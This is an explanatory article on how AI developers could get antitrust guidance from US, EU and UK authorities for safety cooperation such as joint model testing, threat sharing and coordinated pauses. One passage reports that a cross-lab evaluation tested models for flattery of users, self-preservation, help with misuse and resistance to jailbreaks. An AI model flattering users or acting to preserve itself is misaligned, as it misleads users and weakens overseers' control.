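# Advance antitrust guidance for AI safety cooperation: business review letters, advisory opinions and what enforcers have said

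## What is advance antitrust guidance, and why would AI developers want it?

Advance antitrust guidance is what a competition authority tells a firm about conduct the firm is still considering. Antitrust law (called competition law outside the United States) limits the agreements that rival companies may make, in broad terms that leave much to the courts' judgment. A company unsure whether a planned agreement is lawful can ask the authority whether it would object. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have procedures for this. These procedures matter to artificial intelligence because the companies that build the most capable AI systems compete directly, and some of them want to cooperate on making those systems safe.

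Suppose two of these developers want to run their own safety tests on each other's unreleased models and report what they find. A second team with different tests may catch what the first team missed. But two of a handful of leading firms would also each learn what the other's next product can do and, very likely, when it will come out. The agreement is probably lawful if the companies design it with care, but their lawyers cannot be certain, and a mistake could be expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic at one point came near to a deal to test each other's systems, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*.

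### What the law forbids

The basic US rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court decided long ago that the act prohibits only unreasonable restraints, as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, explains in its guide to the antitrust laws. Read literally, the act would ban even an ordinary business partnership, since partners stop competing with each other. Courts mostly use one of two tests to decide whether a restraint is unreasonable.

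Under the per se rule, a court condemns certain agreements without examining their effects. Price fixing is the standard example. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil*, the Supreme Court held that agreements to fix prices are unlawful in themselves, and Justia's *Antitrust Law Cases Outline* adds that defendants cannot excuse such an agreement by pointing to the market abuses they meant it to cure. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Nicholas Felstead (2025) considers AI labs that promise not to undercut one another so that each can afford its safety research, and concludes that a court could still apply the per se rule.

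Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harms and benefits to competition. *Broadcast Music v. CBS*, for example, concerned the "blanket" licence that organisations such as Broadcast Music sell, which covers the songs of many composers at one price. Competing composers are technically setting a price together, but no composer could offer that licence alone, and the Supreme Court refused to treat it as per se unlawful.

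The words "benefits to competition" matter to anyone who wants to cooperate on safety, because a safety benefit alone may not count. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition led to unsafe work. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy" of the antitrust laws. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), an early report on how AI developers could make checkable claims about their systems, quotes that passage. In a panel of antitrust experts published in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one contributor read the case as arguably barring defendants from offsetting harm to competition with other kinds of benefits. On that reading, it is much safer for developers to argue that joint testing improves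 their products than that competing less protects the public.

European law arrives at similar results by a different route. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between firms that have as their "object or effect" the restriction of competition, and it makes them void. Its list of examples includes agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", which is uncomfortably close to a description of an agreement to slow down AI. Article 101(3) then lifts the prohibition for an agreement that meets four conditions:

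- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- It imposes no restriction that is not indispensable to those aims.
- It does not give the parties the possibility of eliminating competition for a substantial part of the products.

Labs could make a decent case that joint safety testing promotes technical progress, but they would find it harder to show that each exchange of information between them was indispensable.

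The United Kingdom kept nearly the same wording in the Chapter I prohibition of the Competition Act 1998, with matching conditions for exemption in section 9. Since January 2025 the prohibition has also covered agreements carried out abroad that are likely to have an immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect on trade within the country. A single contract between two San Francisco companies that sell their chatbots worldwide may therefore have to comply with all three bodies of law.

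Until May 2004, a company could notify an agreement to the Office of Fair Trading, then the UK competition authority, and ask for an individual exemption. The UK and the EU ended their notification systems at the same time. Companies now have to judge for themselves whether they meet the conditions for exemption, and informal guidance gives them some help when that judgment is difficult.

### Who can bring a case

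The US Department of Justice (DOJ) can bring civil cases and is the only body that can prosecute antitrust crimes. The maximum penalties under the Sherman Act are $100 million for a corporation, and $1 million and ten years in prison for an individual. Prosecutors usually reserve criminal charges for clear and intentional violations such as price fixing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can challenge the same conduct under its own statute, which bans "unfair methods of competition". State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents, or under their states' own antitrust laws.

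Private plaintiffs can also sue, without waiting for an agency to act, and they bring most US antitrust cases. A plaintiff who proves harm collects three times the damages and can ask the court to stop the conduct. On September 18, 2026, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their theory that the companies' leaders agreed in public to slow AI development, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less.

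The European Commission and the member states' competition authorities and courts enforce Article 101 in the European Union. In the United Kingdom, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is the main enforcer, and some sector regulators share its powers. A company that breaks the UK rules risks heavy fines and damages claims from consumers, customers and competitors, according to HCR Law's *Anti competitive agreements in the UK legal framework*. A favourable answer from one authority therefore still leaves many others free to sue.

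### What AI developers might do together

Safety cooperation means joint work by competing AI developers to reduce the risks of their systems. The argument for it is that competition gives each lab a reason to cut corners, which the lab would not have if it could count on its rivals to hold back too. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) lists half a dozen forms of cooperation, which carry very different levels of legal risk.

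Sharing information about threats is the least sensitive kind of cooperation. A lab might warn its rivals about a new way to defeat a model's safeguards, or describe an accident or near miss so that others can avoid it. A warning about an attack reveals almost nothing about prices or future products, but the risk grows if the labs go on to discuss the unreleased model that was attacked. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing agreement for its members in March 2025, though it has published little about how the exchange works.

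Joint testing goes further, and it has a well-documented precedent. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards to allow the tests. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared their scores with those of four of its own models. The results showed differences that would interest any customer. In OpenAI's tests for made-up facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less and got more wrong. The Claude models did well at keeping to their built-in instructions when a user pushed against them, but were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to talk them out of their safeguards. Anthropic looked for problems such as flattery of users, self-preservation and help with misuse,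 according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*.

All of those models were already on the market, so neither company learned much about the other's plans. Felstead suggests that the companies may have stopped there because they feared regulators. But a company also has ordinary commercial reasons to keep an unreleased model from its closest rival, and the published account of the tests doesn't establish which mattered more. It seems clear that pre-release testing would raise a harder legal question, because the labs would be sharing competitively sensitive information. Pooling computing power or jointly building models for safety research would raise the same question, to the extent that either lets one lab see what another is working on.

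Common standards also affect companies that don't help set them. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies have been planning their own safety standards body, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Shared standards would make the labs' safety claims easier to compare and could raise the minimum that everyone meets. They could also impose costs that three very large companies can afford but a smaller rival can't. One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panellists pointed to a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

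Agreed limits on release or development are the most sensitive of all. Courts ordinarily treat an agreement to restrict output as they treat price fixing, since holding back supply is another way for a cartel to raise prices, and a joint pause holds back the supply of new models whatever its motive. Much still depends on who promises what to whom. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would stop work on it and the others, once notified, would pause work on similar models until adequate precautions were in place. They described four versions, and Felstead works out the US antitrust risk of each:

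- **Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.** The risk is small, because section 1 requires an agreement and here there is none.
- **Developers sign a contract to pause.** This looks like a plain restriction of output between competitors, and the risk of per se condemnation is considerable.
- **Each developer separately hires the same auditor, and promises to pause if the auditor reports a failed test, its own or a rival's.** One firm's failure still suppresses another firm's output. But an independent auditor and objective tests would give the companies an argument for the rule of reason.
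- **A law requires the pause.** Obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

Even the signed contract might escape the per se rule. Courts have sometimes declined to apply it to arrangements they have little experience with, or in industries where rivals must agree on some restraints for the product to exist (a sports league needs common rules before anyone can play). AI models can exist without an agreement to pause, so the better argument seems to be that courts have little experience with such agreements. That argument is a weak basis for signing a contract when plaintiffs can claim triple damages.

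The line between acting alone and making an agreement can be thin. OpenAI's charter promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it would presumably need the rival's consent to assist, and at that point there may be an agreement to restrict output.

### Three ways to reduce the doubt

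In 2024, Anthropic told a US government agency that regulators should clarify what safety coordination current antitrust laws permit. Without that clarity, a cautious company might drop a lawful project because it cannot be sure the project is lawful. It is hard to know how often this happens, because the evidence is largely what the labs themselves have told officials, and a lab that would rather not cooperate could use antitrust as an excuse. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that the companies already have more room for collective safety work than the public debate suggests. But even a lawyer who agrees with Miller may want an authority's view before two rivals give each other access to their unreleased models.

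People who ask for "clarity" may mean different things. **Individual guidance** is an authority's answer to particular firms about a particular plan. In a favourable answer, often called a comfort letter, the authority says that it does not intend to act, but this does not change the law. **General guidance** consists of guidelines and policy statements for all firms, which each company must apply to its own facts. Guidelines sometimes include a safety zone, a set of conditions (often a ceiling on market share) under which enforcers will ordinarily not challenge a collaboration.

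An **exemption** goes further and removes conduct from the reach of antitrust law. In the United States, this normally requires a statute. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, for instance, lets companies exchange information about cyber threats for cybersecurity purposes without violating the antitrust laws. In Britain, ministers can also exempt whole categories of agreement by order, on the CMA's recommendation. Some statutes offer protection short of an exemption. The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act keeps qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and can limit a plaintiff to actual damages, though it excludes agreements that restrict output.

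The difference got blurred in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, because no US agency has a procedure of that name for agreements between competitors. The procedures that do exist for individual guidance are these:

- **Business review letter:** the Antitrust Division of the DOJ states its present enforcement intention about conduct that a firm proposes.
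- **Advisory opinion:** the FTC, or its staff, answers a request about proposed conduct.
- **Guidance letter:** the European Commission gives a written, published answer to a novel competition question, under its Informal Guidance Notice of 2022.
- **Short-form opinion:** the CMA publishes its view of a planned agreement that raises a novel question.

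## How does a Department of Justice business review work, and what has it cleared?

The Department of Justice has no authority to give private parties advisory opinions, so in a business review letter the Antitrust Division states its enforcement intentions, not whether the conduct is lawful. The best result a company can get is a short signed letter in which the Division says it has no present intention to sue.

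Business reviews began with the "railroad release", in which the Department of Justice's Antitrust Division agreed in advance not to start criminal antitrust proceedings. The Division later began offering merging companies a statement of its intentions, and then set out the practice in a written procedure, now 28 C.F.R. § 50.6. The Department's *Antitrust Division Business Review Procedure* has eleven short paragraphs, which contain most of what a company needs to know before applying.

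### From the request to the answer

The company applies in writing to the Assistant Attorney General who heads the Division. It can ask only about proposed conduct. Two AI labs that had already tested each other's unreleased models could not get a letter about those tests, though they could presumably ask about a new round. The letter applies only to the parties that joined the request. If OpenAI and Anthropic obtained a letter for a testing scheme and Google signed up a year later, Google could not rely on it.

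Applicants must make "full and true disclosure", including background information, complete copies of the documents that would put the plan into effect, and detailed statements of any oral side understandings. The Division can then ask for any other information it wants, and it also investigates on its own.

Two of the most common kinds of request concern joint ventures and exchanges of business information, and AI safety cooperation would usually be one or the other. The Department of Justice's *What Is A Business Review?* lists what companies can send at the start in such cases. For an information exchange, the list includes:

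- a sample of all the information that the companies would exchange, and the method of exchanging it
- the market shares or capacities of the competitors that would not take part
- the ten largest customers in the market, with an estimate of what each buys in a year
- any safeguards to keep one company's information from reaching its competitors
- every document about whether the exchange is lawful, or about its effect on competition or prices

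Companies planning a joint venture also submit each participant's business plans from the past two years for the products involved. These are heavy demands for an AI lab, because safety test results from an unreleased model are among its most confidential documents. The last item on the list also seems to cover internal messages in which the lab's staff worry that the plan is illegal.

Sending all this at the start is optional, but it qualifies a request for a faster track. The department promises its best effort to answer such requests within 60 to 90 days, though it calls these figures targets and the faster track a pilot that it can change at any time. Without the faster track, the Division has generally taken three to six months, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026). At that pace, a model could be on sale before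 the answer came, so labs would do better to ask about a standing arrangement for testing than about one model.

The Division may refuse to consider a request. If it does review one, it can state its present enforcement intention, favourable or not; decline to give a view; or take any other position or action it considers appropriate, a phrase broad enough to cover a partial answer. Companies can rely only on a written letter signed by the Assistant Attorney General or a delegate, not on an encouraging phone call from the staff. If the Division never responds to a request, it can still sue later.

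The Division can also sue after issuing a favourable letter, because the letter states its intention only as of the letter's date. According to the regulation, the Division has never brought a criminal case after stating that it did not intend to, provided the company had made full and true disclosure. That record would matter to executives, who can go to prison for antitrust crimes. A pending request also leaves a company's other legal duties in place. For example, labs that set up a joint venture large enough to fall under the merger rules would still have to notify the government.

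### Publicity and its price

When the Division tells a company its decision on a business review request, it places the request and its own letter in a file that anyone may ask to see. It adds the supporting information within 30 days, and the file stays open for a year.

A company can ask the Division to delay publication of some or all of this material. It must identify the exact documents or passages, state the shortest period of secrecy it needs, and show good cause, for instance that disclosure would damage its position with customers, suppliers, shareholders or competitors. The department makes the final decision. Even when it agrees, it may issue a press release that names the applicants and describes its answer in general terms. The publication rules are also subject to executive orders and "the national interest". A lab might invoke the national interest exception for test results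 that describe how a model could help someone build a weapon, although the rule was almost certainly not written with such a case in mind.

A company may withdraw its request at any time, but the Division may keep the documents and use them "for all governmental purposes". So a company that asks about a doubtful plan gives prosecutors a well-organised file on it, which is a strong reason not to ask unless its lawyers already expect a favourable answer.

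A company that expects an unfavourable answer can withdraw its request before the Division publishes anything. The public letters therefore probably lean towards approval, and the share of favourable answers among them is a poor estimate of a new applicant's chances. The conditions behind the approvals are more informative because they show which features a plan needs for the Division to be comfortable with it.

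### How often companies have asked

The Division issued more than 150 business review letters between 1991 and 2021, by Morrison Foerster's count, or about five a year. Companies submitted fewer than five requests a year from 2009 to 2019, so roughly two thirds of the letters must date from before 2009. In 2020 they submitted nine, as they looked for quick answers at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The Department of Justice's *Business Reviews* index page from that year lists a special expedited procedure for pandemic requests and an older one for hurricanes.

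Five letters a year is very few for an economy the size of the United States. Most companies planning a joint project evidently settle for their own lawyers' opinion, possibly because of the delay, disclosure and publicity that a review involves.

The Division has sometimes cleared plans that at first seem anticompetitive. In January 2013 it considered a joint venture between a fuel services company and an aviation company that would leave them as the only provider of flight support services at a Connecticut airport. It had no present intention to challenge the venture, in part because it did not expect the deal to harm competition. A small number of competitors therefore does not by itself rule out a favourable letter, which is somewhat reassuring for the AI industry because it has only a handful of leading firms.

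A few letters about technical dangers that competitors shared are more relevant to AI safety. One concerned the Year 2000 problem, the fear that older software would fail when the date rolled over from 1999. The Securities Industry Association wanted its members to exchange information about whether their systems were ready. The usual worry is that competitors who meet to discuss a permitted subject will drift into discussing prices or other competitors. According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Antitrust Division Approves Securities Industry Y2K Plan*, the Division approved the exchange but set limits, including a ban on price information.

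### The electricity industry's letter of 2000

The closest precedent for AI safety cooperation is probably the Department's October 2000 reply to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit that does scientific and technical work for the energy industry. EPRI wanted energy companies to exchange information about the security of their increasingly connected computers. A presidential commission had concluded in 1997 that cooperation within industries was the quickest and most efficient way to protect critical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

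According to the Department of Justice's letter (2000), the plan covered two main kinds of information. Companies would share good security practice, such as how to look for weaknesses, detect and repel a break-in, restore service afterwards and stress-test their defences. They would also share information about weaknesses they had found in particular products, including security test results, proposed fixes and doubts about whether those fixes worked. The makers of the products could join the exchange and respond. EPRI thought this might lead to common security specifications for future equipment, and that the companies might later report attacks to one another as they happened.

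This is remarkably close to what AI developers say they want to share: methods of testing, test results, safeguards that failed, common standards and reports of incidents. EPRI also promised a set of limits:

- Everything the companies exchanged would relate directly to physical security or cybersecurity.
- Nobody would discuss specific prices for equipment or systems, and no company would reveal its own prices, capacity or future plans.
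- Neither EPRI nor any participant would recommend for or against a manufacturer's products, and each company would decide for itself what to buy.
- Every firm directly involved in producing, transmitting or distributing energy could take part on equal terms.

Joel Klein, who then headed the Division, replied that the department was "not presently inclined" to take action. He reasoned, in a single paragraph, that as long as the companies kept to security, the bans on discussing prices, purchasing and future product innovation should be enough to prevent any threat to competition. He added that the exchange could even benefit competition if it made security cheaper and consumers got some of the savings. Klein kept the right to sue if the programme proved anticompetitive in practice.

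This letter is useful to AI developers because the Division cleared an exchange of detailed test results among companies in the same industry, for a purpose much like the developers' own. EPRI made the request for itself and its members, and an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum could presumably do the same.

But the energy companies were mostly sharing flaws in equipment they bought. A utility that warns another about a faulty control system reveals little about the electricity it sells, while an AI lab that shares test results is describing the product it competes with. The ban on discussing future product innovation, which was part of Klein's reason for saying yes, would also be hard to keep if labs shared tests of unreleased models. Labs could reduce these problems, for example by having a separate team run the tests and keep the results from anyone who works on products,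 but they would still be asking the Division to go further than it did for EPRI.

### The cyber-threat exchange of 2014

In April 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission issued a joint policy statement on sharing cybersecurity information. They wrote that antitrust was not, and should not be, a roadblock to legitimate sharing of this kind. They cited the EPRI letter and explained that information about cyber threats is usually very technical and very different from prices, output or business plans.

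Six months later the Division applied the statement to a plan by CyberPoint International, a private security company, to run a platform called TruSTAR on which companies would report cyberattacks to one another. A report could include who was attacking, what they were after, the context of the attack and what had stopped it. Members could anonymously submit reports and discuss them in a forum. Before using the platform, each member had to agree not to share competitively sensitive information.

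The Department of Justice (2014) announced on October 3 that it would not challenge the TruSTAR platform. Bill Baer, then head of the Antitrust Division, concluded that the platform was unlikely to help its members coordinate on prices or anything else they compete over.

The Division applied the rule of reason, looking at the platform's purpose, the type of information on it, and the safeguards against leaks of sensitive information. The lawyers Fagan and Dantiki list the features that seem to have mattered most: the anonymity, the members' promise, membership open to almost any company in good standing, equal treatment for all members from the same industry, and members' ability to encrypt their messages. They add that no single feature was decisive.

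Anonymity would be less useful to AI labs than it was to TruSTAR's members. TruSTAR was open to companies in many industries, so a report could have come from almost any member. If five labs shared reports on attacks against their largest models, the details would often reveal which lab had sent a report. The labs would have to rely more on limiting what a report contains.

That seems feasible for a warning about an attack, and the reasoning in both letters would then apply fairly directly. The letters help much less if the labs want to exchange test scores for an unreleased model.

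After the TruSTAR letter, Venable's *DOJ Letter on Cybersecurity Offers Guidance for Association-Sponsored Information Exchanges* (2014) advised trade associations that more sensitive data should be at least three months old and come from at least five participants, with none contributing more than 25%. It also recommended that associations publish only aggregate figures and that participants not discuss them together. TruSTAR carried reports of current attacks, which the Division accepted because the reports were not commercially sensitive. Applying Venable's rules to safety tests would defeat most of the purpose of sharing them, because a three-month-old average score across several labs' models would not show which model is dangerous or how to fix it.

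In both cases, every company also remained free to decide how to act on what it learned. EPRI's members chose their own equipment and set their own acceptable level of risk, and TruSTAR's members only received information. Labs that agreed to hold back any model that failed a shared test would give up that freedom, and neither letter offers much support for such an agreement.

### Five years without letters

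The programme became inactive at the beginning of the Biden administration in 2021, according to Morrison Foerster, and stayed that way for about five years. The procedure still existed, and the department kept its instructions for applicants online, on a page last updated in June 2023. It is not clear how much of the gap came from officials not wanting to give assurances and how much from companies not asking for them. Requests had already been rare for a decade. In the same period the agencies also withdrew general guidance on information sharing and competitor collaboration, so companies lost most of the alternatives to a letter.

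Gail Slater lost her post as head of the Antitrust Division in February 2026. *After DOJ antitrust firing, Trump's Washington is wide open for mergers* (Hoffman, 2026) interpreted this as a victory for the business-friendly side of the White House. In March the acting head, Omeed Assefi, told a conference that the government wanted to improve its guidance on corporate collaborations and make enforcement more predictable, according to *US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says* (Eichelberger, 2026).

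According to Morrison Foerster, Deputy Assistant Attorney General Dina Kallay announced on July 8, 2026 that the Division would restart business reviews, and gave companies an "open invitation" to apply. She was speaking at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. *The Innovation Dance*, the prepared text of her speech published by the department, is about patents and does not mention business reviews. Kallay may well have added the invitation on the day. Still, a remark at a think tank is a weaker commitment than a formal notice with a timetable would be.

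### Can the Division deliver?

The Division is short of staff, and the law firm Morrison Foerster expects that a reply may well take longer than the three to six months it used to take. The firm also warns that the Division could hold a request for half a year, ask for more documents and then decline to give guidance.

Inexperience may be as much of a problem as the number of staff. Law360's *'Experience Drain' Leaves FTC, DOJ Staffers More Hesitant* reports that a recent head of the Division told job seekers they no longer needed the substantial profile it used to require, and presented this as good news for young attorneys. A request about frontier AI would be difficult for new staff, who would have to judge how much a set of test results reveals about a future product in a market that changes faster than almost any other. Hesitant staff could easily avoid making that judgment, because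 the regulation lets the Division decline requests.

The head of the Division or a delegate has to sign each letter, so it also matters who is in charge. Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers* reports that Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward took over direct oversight of the Division in late June 2026 without a formal announcement. In August, several Democrats at a Senate committee hearing questioned the independence of Adam Candeub, the president's nominee to lead the Division, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Presses DOJ Antitrust Pick On Independence*. A letter lasts only as long as the views of the Division's leaders, who changed every few months in 2026, and a lab might apply under one leader and get its answer from another.

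As of early December 2026, no business review letter issued since Kallay's invitation, and no request from an AI developer, appears to be public. The Division publishes a request only when it acts on it, so a request made in July could still be pending without being public.

AI companies' known request is much bigger. They approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption from antitrust liability, which would let them slow down development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The Division could not grant that exemption in a business review letter. A request to share attack reports or test results would fit the procedure far better, and any lab could send one now.

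## How do Federal Trade Commission advisory opinions differ?

Like the DOJ, the FTC answers questions about planned conduct and normally states only whether it would act against a plan. The main difference is that an FTC opinion can come either from a vote of the commissioners who head the agency or from their staff, without the commissioners' formal approval.

The FTC created its advisory opinion procedure in June 1962. Before that, companies mostly had to infer what was allowed from the cases the agency brought, as Parisi (2025) explains in *Unlocking the Federal Trade Commission's Advisory Opinions*.

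### Who answers, and when nobody does

Sections 1.1 to 1.4 of the FTC's *16 CFR Part 1* contain the rules. Any person, partnership or corporation can ask about a course of action that it proposes to pursue. The Commission itself will consider the request in either of two situations:

- The matter involves a substantial or novel question of fact or law, and neither the Commission nor the courts have set a clear precedent.
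- The subject of the request, and the publication of the advice, are of significant public interest.

Staff can answer requests that don't warrant a Commission opinion. A plan by leading AI developers to test each other's unreleased models would seem to qualify for a Commission opinion on both grounds, but the developers might not get one. The FTC's *Guidance From the Bureau of Competition*, informal staff advice from 2011, says that staff issue most opinions, even when the applicant asks for the Commission's view. Staff opinions also offer less protection, because the Commission's promise not to proceed against anyone who relied on advice in good faith covers only the Commission's own advice.

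The FTC doesn't answer hypothetical questions. It also ordinarily turns down a request if substantially the same conduct is under investigation or is the subject of a current proceeding involving the FTC or another government agency. The subscribers' September 2026 lawsuit against four AI companies is a private case, so it shouldn't block a request by itself, but a state attorney general's case over the same conduct could.

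The third ground for refusal is probably a bigger obstacle for AI labs. The FTC ordinarily declines a request if it could reach an informed opinion only after extensive investigation or testing. Its staff work mainly from what the applicant sends, which they don't routinely check, and they can't compel anyone else to provide information. The Bureau therefore recommends the procedure for cases where the important market facts are fairly clear and the answer is unlikely to depend on market power. An agreement among most of the leading AI labs is close to the opposite case, because staff would have to decide which models compete with which, and that may change within months.

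Even when staff can't predict a plan's effects on competition, they can sometimes tell an applicant whether it would be per se illegal. That could be useful to labs considering, for example, a scheme that lets an independent auditor trigger a pause. If staff concluded that the rule of reason applies, the labs would know that staff don't regard the scheme as equivalent to price fixing. That conclusion wouldn't clear the scheme, and a court could still disagree with it.

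### From request to publication

An applicant writes to the Secretary of the Commission, names the companies involved, cites the relevant law and states all the facts it believes to be material. Applicants pay no fee. Staff are likely to ask why the companies want to engage in the proposed conduct, why they chose this structure, and whether a less restrictive version would work. Staff will also discuss a possible request before the applicant files it, and may read a draft.

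Companies can make some preparations while they wait. The Bureau says, for example, that competitors planning a joint venture may discuss its structure and goals with potential customers as long as they don't yet agree on prices or other important terms. By the same logic, labs could presumably write test protocols and choose a secure facility, but not start exchanging results. If a request describes conduct that has already begun, staff will refuse to consider it and may open an investigation instead. OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore need to explain how any new testing programme differed from what they did in 2025.

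Staff have issued some opinions within weeks, but several months is more typical. The FTC publishes the advice and the request, including names, immediately after the applicant receives the answer. Applicants can ask the FTC to withhold trade secrets and competitively sensitive information. If its General Counsel denies the request, the applicant gets ten days' notice before publication.

A company can withdraw a DOJ request at any time, but the FTC may refuse a withdrawal if it has already spent considerable time and effort on the request and the opinion would educate the public. It generally refuses when the applicant wants to withdraw only because it expects an unfavorable opinion. A lab that applies to the FTC therefore takes a greater risk that an unfavorable opinion will be published, which private plaintiffs could then quote. For the same reason, the FTC's published opinions may be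 less skewed toward approvals than the DOJ's letters, although neither set includes companies that staff discouraged in an early phone call.

### What the FTC has accepted from competing doctors

By Parisi's count, 119 of the 134 competition opinions on the FTC's website concern health care. Companies in the sector often asked about an exemption that lets non-profit institutions buy supplies at special prices, which is of little use to AI developers. The more relevant opinions are about independent doctors who want to negotiate with health insurers as a group.

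Doctors in separate practices compete, so an agreement on their fees is ordinarily price fixing. The Supreme Court condemned one such agreement under the per se rule in *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982). FTC staff have nevertheless accepted joint negotiation when the doctors also combined enough of their medical work to offer something new. Combining work in this way is called clinical integration, and three opinions show what it involves.

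**MedSouth (2002).** Several hundred doctors in the Denver area planned to share clinical information electronically, adopt common treatment guidelines and measure each doctor's performance against them. They would also negotiate contracts together. Staff decided not to recommend a challenge. They thought the programme could improve care and that the joint contracts were reasonably related to it. But the group included so many of the area's doctors that it might gain power over prices. Staff gave great weight to its members remaining free to deal with insurers individually, and said they would monitor the group's behaviour. In 2007 they reviewed the programme in operation and left their favourable opinion in place.

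**TriState Health Partners (2009).** Doctors and a hospital in Hagerstown, Maryland, proposed a similar programme. Members would have to follow shared guidelines, use a common computer system and accept performance reviews. Staff again gave weight to the doctors' joint work and to insurers' freedom to contract with members outside the network.

The **Norman PHO** opinion (2013) concerned a network of doctors and a hospital system in Norman, Oklahoma. According to Parisi, staff compared the network's plans with earlier court cases and examined how it might affect competing doctors and firms at other levels of the market, and what efficiencies it might produce. Staff had "no present intention to recommend" an enforcement action. As in the other two cases, members had to stay free to contract outside the network.

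Staff also attach more general conditions to their opinions. In a 2010 letter to a hospital in Yakima, Washington, they reserved the right to revoke the opinion if the programme caused substantial harm to competition, if its members used it for improper purposes or if the facts changed significantly.

The doctors' case for negotiating together depended on their shared guidelines and reviews, without which they would simply have been competitors agreeing on fees. AI labs that only promised one another to delay their models would be in much the same position. If they also ran a joint testing programme, with common protocols and shared facilities, they could at least argue that some restriction helped make the programme work.

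I don't think this would get them very far with a release limit, though.

Each lab could read the same test results and decide for itself whether to release a model, so the labs would have to explain why joint testing requires a joint release decision.

Labs would also need to design any monitoring carefully, because cartels monitor their members too. Reviews of doctors' performance helped persuade staff that the integration was real, but the doctors were checking the quality of care. Labs would similarly face less antitrust risk if they checked whether a member had run the agreed tests properly than if they checked whether it had kept to a release schedule.

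### A shared list of dismissed agents

One opinion from outside health care concerns information closer to what AI labs might exchange. In 2013 the Money Services Round Table, a trade association of money transmitters, wanted to build a database of former agents whom its members had terminated for breaking the law or their contracts. Parisi reports that FTC staff applied the rule of reason and considered the nature and quantity of the information, why the companies wanted to share it, and how they would structure and control the exchange.

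Three safeguards reassured them. A third party would maintain and secure the database, participation was voluntary, and each company would assess the risk for itself before deciding whether to appoint a listed agent.

AI developers could copy this design almost directly to warn one another about customers they had cut off for using models in cyberattacks. Each developer would still decide whom to serve. But the opinion, like the electricity industry's letter, is less useful for developers that want to share test results for unreleased models.

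### Choosing between the two agencies

The FTC lists 134 competition opinions since 1982, roughly three a year, which is even fewer than the DOJ's business review letters. Only 15 concern industries other than health care, and those date from 1984 to 2013, about one every two years. Parisi suggests that the narrow criteria and the vague "public interest" test may put companies off. He also points out that Australia's competition authority can grant businesses protection from legal action, which gives them a reason to apply that American companies lack.

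Companies can't always choose which agency handles their request. The FTC and the DOJ have a clearance procedure that assigns requests according to jurisdiction and familiarity with the industry. The FTC has no jurisdiction over some non-profits and has referred requests involving them to the DOJ. The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit, but the FTC may still have jurisdiction over it because its members are mostly large commercial companies. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court held that the FTC has jurisdiction over a non-profit association that provides substantial economic benefits to its for-profit members. It would make sense for the Forum's lawyers to call both agencies before drafting a request.

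For most AI safety cooperation, the DOJ looks like the better first choice. It has already cleared two exchanges of security information, it investigates on its own, and it lets applicants withdraw. The DOJ's view matters even more if a plan could be mistaken for a limit on output, because only the DOJ can prosecute and an FTC opinion doesn't bind it. The FTC would suit a narrower plan that staff can assess from written submissions, such as the database of banned customers. It would also suit labs that want the commissioners to vote on a novel question and can accept the risk of a public refusal.

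### The guidance programme of 2026

In 2026 the FTC announced a new guidance programme in its Bureau of Consumer Protection. The programme does not revive advisory opinions on competition. Christopher Mufarrige, the bureau's director, described it on the FTC's website as a way for people to identify "genuine ambiguities" in the Commission's rules, conflicts between a rule and a statute or another rule, and other significant issues within the rules.

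Businesses submit questions through a form, and the bureau may publish its answers, according to CFO Dive. It won't answer if a company only wants a rule restated, if existing guidance already covers the question, or if the company is trying to reduce its responsibility for compliance.

Lawyers at Wilson Sonsini wrote in Law360's *Contact Lens Rule's Evolution Steers FTC Guidance Program* that the programme also aims to safeguard competition. Their example, the Contact Lens Rule, is a consumer protection rule that can also affect competition between sellers. An agreement between AI labs raises a different question because it falls under antitrust statutes, not a Commission rule like this one. The announcement does not change the procedure for competition opinions.

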